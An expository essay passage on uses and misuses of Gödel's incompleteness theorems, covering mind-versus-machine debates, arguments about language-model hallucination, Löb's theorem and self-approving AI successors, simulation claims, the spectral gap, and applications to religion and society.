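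Half of each "neither" claim has an easy proof. If "people can prove that A" simply means A, then people can prove every truth, all the axioms of EAT hold, no machine matches the mind, and no sentence is absolutely undecidable. EAT therefore cannot refute Gödel's own opinion. Reinhardt's and Carlson's constructions prove the other half by showing that EAT cannot refute mechanism.

EAT's assumptions favor opponents of mechanism, since they describe people who never make mistakes and know all of logic. Koellner chose EAT for that reason. If even these assumptions do not prove that minds surpass machines, weaker ones will not. The result does not rule out a proof from additional assumptions, but Lucas and Penrose have not stated any that would suffice. Koellner also proved the disjunction in DTK, a system where truth and provability can apply to sentences about truth and provability.

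Another of Reinhardt's theorems shows that the limit on self-knowledge has little to do with machines. Let F be any property of sentences definable in the language, even one that no program could check. Suppose people can prove "if A has F, then A" for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "D does not have F". If D had F, then D would be true, so D would not have F. So D lacks F and is true. People can follow this argument, so they can prove both D and that D lacks F. Therefore, no definition that people can prove reliable covers everything they can prove, whether or not it describes a machine.

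### Whether "absolutely provable" is definite enough

All these results assume that the question of which sentences people can in principle prove has a definite answer. Koellner grants this for the sake of argument but is sceptical of the terms of the debate. He compares entering the debate to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once one accepts an implausible scenario.

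Feferman calls it "hubris" to think that mathematics alone can determine what mathematicians can or cannot do. He also objects to identifying the mind with the set of sentences it can prove. Linguists want to know how speakers produce correct sentences, not just which sentences are correct, and a mechanist should similarly want to explain how people find proofs.

Feferman bases his alternative on the fact that mathematicians keep adding new concepts. They accept induction for any property of numbers, not just those expressible in the language of PA, as Field and Dummett also held. He suggests that a finite number of such open-ended rules might govern all mathematical reasoning. People would then follow fixed rules mechanically, but no program could list everything they might prove, because they could always expand their vocabulary. He admits this is speculative. If he is right, the question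 of whether a machine could list K has no clear answer, and Gödel's two alternatives are not the only possibilities.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson reached a different conclusion in a 2016 essay. He counts a sentence as absolutely provable if some possible creature could come to know it by a normal mathematical process, and he argues that every mathematical truth meets this condition. For any such truth, there could be creatures who find it obvious and accept it as an axiom. These creatures would not be right by luck, because mathematical truths could not have been false.

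On this definition, no mathematical problem is absolutely undecidable, and Gödel's disjunction then implies that no machine lists all the provable sentences. But each of the creatures could be a machine with a different axiom built in, so this result would not show that any individual mind surpasses every machine, which is what Gödel wanted to show. Critics can also doubt that a creature knows a sentence is true merely because it cannot help believing it.

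Barcsák's *The Ethics of Logic* (2025) starts from Gödel's disjunction to ask whether using formal systems brings ethical commitments with it. On the original question, Rachael Alvir says in Wolchover's 2026 column that it is "far from obvious" that there are mathematical questions with no solution. She points out that Gödel often discussed an infinite sequence of acceptable systems, each more powerful than the last, in which every well-formulated question might have an answer. Feferman's theorem shows that such sequences exist for arithmetic, but choosing the right one requires knowledge that the incompleteness theorems do not provide.

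## Claims about artificial intelligence, physics and religion

Lucas, Penrose and Gödel applied the incompleteness theorems to mathematical reasoning, where the theorems' conditions at least plausibly hold. Other writers have applied them to chatbots, the universe, God and society. Torkel Franzén examined many such claims in a 2005 book on the use and abuse of Gödel's theorem. His approach amounts to asking whether a claim concerns an effectively axiomatised theory that contains arithmetic, and whether it uses only what the theorems establish about which sentences such a theory proves.

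A theory about something other than numbers can meet the theorems' arithmetic requirement if arithmetic can be translated into it, as it can into ZFC. Translating the theory into arithmetic is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a simple theory of ancestors can be translated into arithmetic, but this does not make that theory incomplete.

The theorems establish incompleteness only in the arithmetical part of a theory. Franzén wrote that they do not rule out a complete theory of stars, ghosts and cats, as long as none of its statements about them can be interpreted as statements about natural numbers.

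### Why language models make things up

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce confident falsehoods called hallucinations. In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue that no improvement can eliminate them, citing the first incompleteness theorem. They imagine a model that outputs the sentence S, "there exist true facts beyond the facts in my training database". If S is false, the model has hallucinated. If S is true, they say, no fact in the database can verify it, and they count unverifiable outputs as hallucinations too.

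The argument departs from Gödel's theorem when it treats the database as a theory. A database is a list of facts without rules of inference, so nothing is provable or unprovable in it. S is also easy to prove, because the database is finite and there are infinitely many truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. The conclusion then depends on calling a true sentence a hallucination and assuming that the model outputs S.

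Even in an actual formal theory, incompleteness leaves some questions unanswered without making any answer wrong. Suppose a program searches for a proof in PA for an hour and replies "I don't know" if it finds none. If PA is sound, the program never gives a false answer about arithmetic. But no program can answer yes or no to every arithmetical question and always be right.

Banerjee and colleagues use Turing's results in the later steps of their argument. They say that, because of the halting problem, a model cannot determine in advance what it will output, so it could output anything, including falsehoods. But Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that predicts what every program will do, and a particular program can still work correctly. For example, a program that adds two numbers gets the right answer without predicting it first. In the step about fact-checking, they count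 an output as a hallucination if it differs by even one character from an ideal model's output, so a correct answer worded differently would count as one.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, also applies the second theorem to language models "as complex formal systems" and concludes that they cannot avoid logical inconsistencies. This gets the theorem backwards, because the theories that cannot prove their own consistency are the consistent ones. An article from the business school IMD presents Gödel's theorems as the deeper reason for hallucination and as a limit on what any intelligence can achieve.

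*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves an impossibility theorem about language models, using a diagonal argument rather than incompleteness. For any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable function, representing the correct answers, on which every model in the list goes wrong infinitely often. One can construct such a function by making its answer to question n differ from the answers of the first n models. These answers count as correct only because someone chose them to disagree with the models, so the theorem does not apply to answers fixed in advance, such as the capital of France.

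Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that theorem but show that it has little practical meaning, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Infinitely many questions are longer than a million words, for example, but almost nobody asks one. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can in principle come as close to zero as one likes, though they do not show that developers can collect enough data. They also point out that an independent sentence does not force a model into error. A model asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true can answer that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it.

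### The statistical explanation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute hallucination to how language models are trained and tested. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They show that this leads to falsehoods even if every sentence in the text is true.

The proof compares producing sentences with judging them. Suppose there are N plausible falsehoods, and a test in which half the sentences are true ones, drawn as in the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The model judges a sentence "true" if its probability of producing that sentence is above 1/N. Each falsehood wrongly marked "true" then has a probability above 1/N of appearing in the model's output, but only 1/(2N) of appearing in the test, so these falsehoods make up more than twice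 as large a share of the output as of the test. A similar argument covers true sentences marked "false". The model's rate of false output is therefore at least about twice its error rate as a judge, with corrections that are small when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and the model's probabilities match the training text on average.

Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern connects a person to a date and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. It will rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since they appear many times. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no program, however advanced, could sort the photographs by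 the pets' birthdays.

An earlier version of the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer, so guessing can only help. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

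Kalai and colleagues propose that questions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered the score under ordinary scoring. It raised the score when the questions stated the scoring rule.

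The theorem about birthdays applies only to the first stage of training, and the part about tests is an argument about incentives, not a proof. But this explanation predicts which facts models will get wrong, which Gödel's theorem cannot do because it concerns independent sentences of arithmetic, and a statement of someone's birthday is not one. The problem persists. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found in November that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the others, so expressed doubt was only a weak guide to errors.

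### Löb's theorem

Gödel's methods do apply to a program that acts only on what it can prove. The relevant result is Löb's theorem, which limits how far a theory can prove that its own proofs are sound.

> Löb's theorem. Let T be an effectively axiomatised theory that contains PA, and let A be a sentence. If T proves "if A is provable in T, then A", then T proves A.

Trusting T's proofs means accepting "if A is provable in T, then A" for every sentence A, but T proves this conditional only when it already proves A. The second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is 0 = 1. The conditional is then equivalent to Con(T), so T proves Con(T) only if T proves 0 = 1.

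The proof uses the derivability conditions D1 to D3, the three facts about provability that also give the second theorem. As before, □A expresses that A is provable in T. Suppose T proves "if □A, then A".

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that T proves "L if and only if (if □L, then A)".
2. T therefore proves "if L, then (if □L, then A)". By D1 and D2, T proves "if □L, then (if □□L, then □A)".
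3. By D3, T proves "if □L, then □□L". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if □L, then □A".
4. By the assumption about A, T proves "if □L, then A". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By D1, T proves □L. With step 4, T proves A.

Löb's theorem also answers a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H that T proves equivalent to "H is provable in T", and Henkin asked whether T proves H or H is independent of T. T proves "if H is provable in T, then H", so the theorem implies that T proves H, whereas Gödel's sentence is independent of T if T is 1-consistent.

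### Programs that approve their successors

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft about a program that can replace itself with a better one. Suppose the program acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It evaluates a faster successor that uses the same theory and rule.

The first program can prove that the successor never performs an action b unless T proves "b is safe". To approve the successor, it needs to conclude that b really is safe. The natural way is to prove "if T proves 'b is safe', then b is safe" for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. The first program would therefore have to find its own safety proof for everything the successor might do, but the point of building a more capable successor is that nobody can work out all its actions in advance.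 LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

A program can avoid the problem by approving only successors that use a weaker theory, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. For example, ZFC proves that every arithmetical theorem of PA is true, so a program that uses ZFC can approve one that uses PA, which could in turn approve only a program with a still weaker theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that the draft contains two ways round this, each an endless sequence of programs in which every program can justify starting the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. The paper adds its own solution, which replaces provability with a notion of what one may rightly assert.

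The difficulty also arises outside theories of arithmetic. Most models of rational agents in game theory and computer science rely on the usual logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It proposes two replacements that keep most of the usual principles but do not lead to Löb's theorem.

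Another response is to drop the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results for agents that reason this way and choose what they expect to turn out best. They assume that the outcome depends only on what an agent does, not on how it is built. An agent that rewrites itself then gets the same outcome as it would by leaving itself alone and behaving as the rewritten version would, so it never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself.

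Demski and colleagues call this "not very satisfying", because the agent settles its whole plan in one calculation and never has to trust a later version of itself whose choices it cannot foresee. For agents that decide one step at a time, their result at first requires that the agent's separate choices never work against each other, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then look for more realistic conditions, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens one of these to allow an error that vanishes on average as the agent learns.

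Löb's theorem passes Franzén's test here, since a program that acts only on proofs in T is limited by what T proves. The theorem shows only that the first program cannot give this kind of proof that its successor is safe, which does not mean the successor is unsafe. The result also does not apply directly to today's language models, which do not require a proof before they act.

### Whether the universe could be a simulation

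Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a consistent, effectively axiomatised theory that contains arithmetic and is therefore incomplete. They identify its unprovable truths with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of particular black holes. To cover these facts, they add a truth predicate whose axioms no program can list, and suppose that it is "actualized in nature". They conclude that a simulation would leave out part of physics because it runs on an algorithm.

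A final theory of physics might well meet the conditions of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. But the paper defines a true sentence of the theory as one that is true of the natural numbers, so the unprovable truths it gets from the theorem are about numbers. It gives no argument that any of them describes a black hole.

The paper also misstates Chaitin's theorem, claiming that every sufficiently complex sentence is independent of the theory. The theorem concerns sentences about complexity, such as "no program of at most a million symbols prints n". The sentence n = n can be made as complex as one likes by choosing a large enough number n without any pattern, yet it has a one-line proof.

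In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) makes the more basic objection that a simulation has to run but does not have to prove anything. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Patterns in this game can imitate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can always predict whether a pattern will eventually settle down. A computer can still run any finite pattern for as many steps as one likes, so incompleteness does not rule out simulating the game.

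Proving that no computer could simulate the universe would require finding a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce, and Redden notes that nobody has found one. Faizal and colleagues treat undecidable questions in physics as evidence for their extra layer of truth, and they cite Lucas and Penrose for the idea that people can grasp truths that no algorithm reaches. But the Game of Life has undecidable questions without any extra layer, and the Lucas and Penrose argument has not withstood criticism. Faizal and colleagues are therefore assuming that part of nature is non-algorithmic, and their conclusion about simulation depends on that assumption.

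### The spectral gap

Some questions in physics are undecidable. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved this for the question of whether a material is gapped. A material is gapped if its spectral gap, the difference in energy between its lowest-energy state and the states above it, stays above some fixed size however large the material is. Whether a material is gapped affects how it behaves at low temperatures.

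"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" considers a flat square lattice of atoms in which each atom interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. For a given Turing machine and input, it constructs interactions that make the lattice's lowest-energy state encode the successive steps of the computation. Patterns of tiles that never repeat provide areas of every size for the machine to run in. Whether the material has a spectral gap then depends on whether the machine halts, so an algorithm that could always determine this would solve the halting problem.

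Incompleteness also follows. If ZFC is 1-consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove that the machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction halts, so it can neither prove nor disprove that the corresponding material is gapped.

This result passes Franzén's test because Cubitt and his colleagues proved the link between the physical question and the arithmetical one, which is the step missing from the argument about black holes. However, it concerns only how a lattice behaves as its size grows without end. A computer can in principle calculate the energies of any finite lattice. The materials are also artificial, with a very large number of possible states for each atom. And the theorem gives no reason to think that any physical process does what a Turing machine cannot.

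### Kiefer on the continuum

In Wolchover's column, Claus Kiefer, a physicist at the University of Cologne, draws a different conclusion from undecidability. Current physics describes space and time as a continuum, with as many points as there are real numbers. The axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis, which is a claim about how many real numbers there are. Kiefer says a final theory should have no undecidable statements, so it should not involve a continuum. He also attributes the undecidability of the spectral gap to the assumption that the atoms exist in a continuum.

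The spectral gap proof does not support Kiefer. Its atoms sit at separate points of a lattice, which one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this is the kind of space he recommends. The undecidability comes from the halting problem, as Faizal and colleagues correctly state.

Replacing the continuum with separate points would not remove incompleteness. A theory in which one can number the points and add and multiply those numbers contains arithmetic, so the first theorem applies to it. The theory of the real numbers, by contrast, is complete.

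It is also doubtful that the continuum hypothesis could affect a prediction. Suppose a computer could calculate a theory's prediction for a measurement to any required accuracy. A statement of the prediction's first ten digits is then arithmetical, and adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC does not change which arithmetical sentences can be proved. Kiefer has other reasons for doubting the continuum that do not depend on undecidability, such as the infinite results that appear in calculations about particles.

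### God and society

Some religious writers argue that, since no system can prove its own consistency, the universe must depend on something outside it, which is God. The universe is not a theory, so the second theorem does not apply to it. The argument also fails as an analogy, because PA's consistency is proved in another theory, such as ZFC, which is also incomplete.

Others use the theorems against religion. Franzén discusses the argument that the Bible cannot contain all the answers because Gödel showed that no system is complete. The Bible has no formal language or rules of inference, so the theorems do not apply to it. It leaves many questions open because it does not mention them. The theorems also do not rule out an all-knowing God. They imply that no algorithm can recognise all the arithmetical truths, but a being who knew them all would not need an algorithm.

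Gödel wrote a proof of God's existence in the tradition of Anselm and Leibniz. It starts from axioms about "positive" properties and does not use the incompleteness theorems.

The best-known social application comes from the French philosopher Régis Debray. He claimed that no organised system can exist without closure and that none can be closed by its own elements alone. He called this a generalisation of Gödel's theorem and used it to explain why societies need something sacred or external to hold them together. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont objected in a 1997 book on the misuse of science by French intellectuals that Gödel's theorem has no logical connection with the organisation of societies.

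Debray might still be right that groups need a shared founder, myth or enemy. Historians and anthropologists could test this by looking for societies that have none of these. Finding some would count against his claim but would not affect Gödel's theorem.
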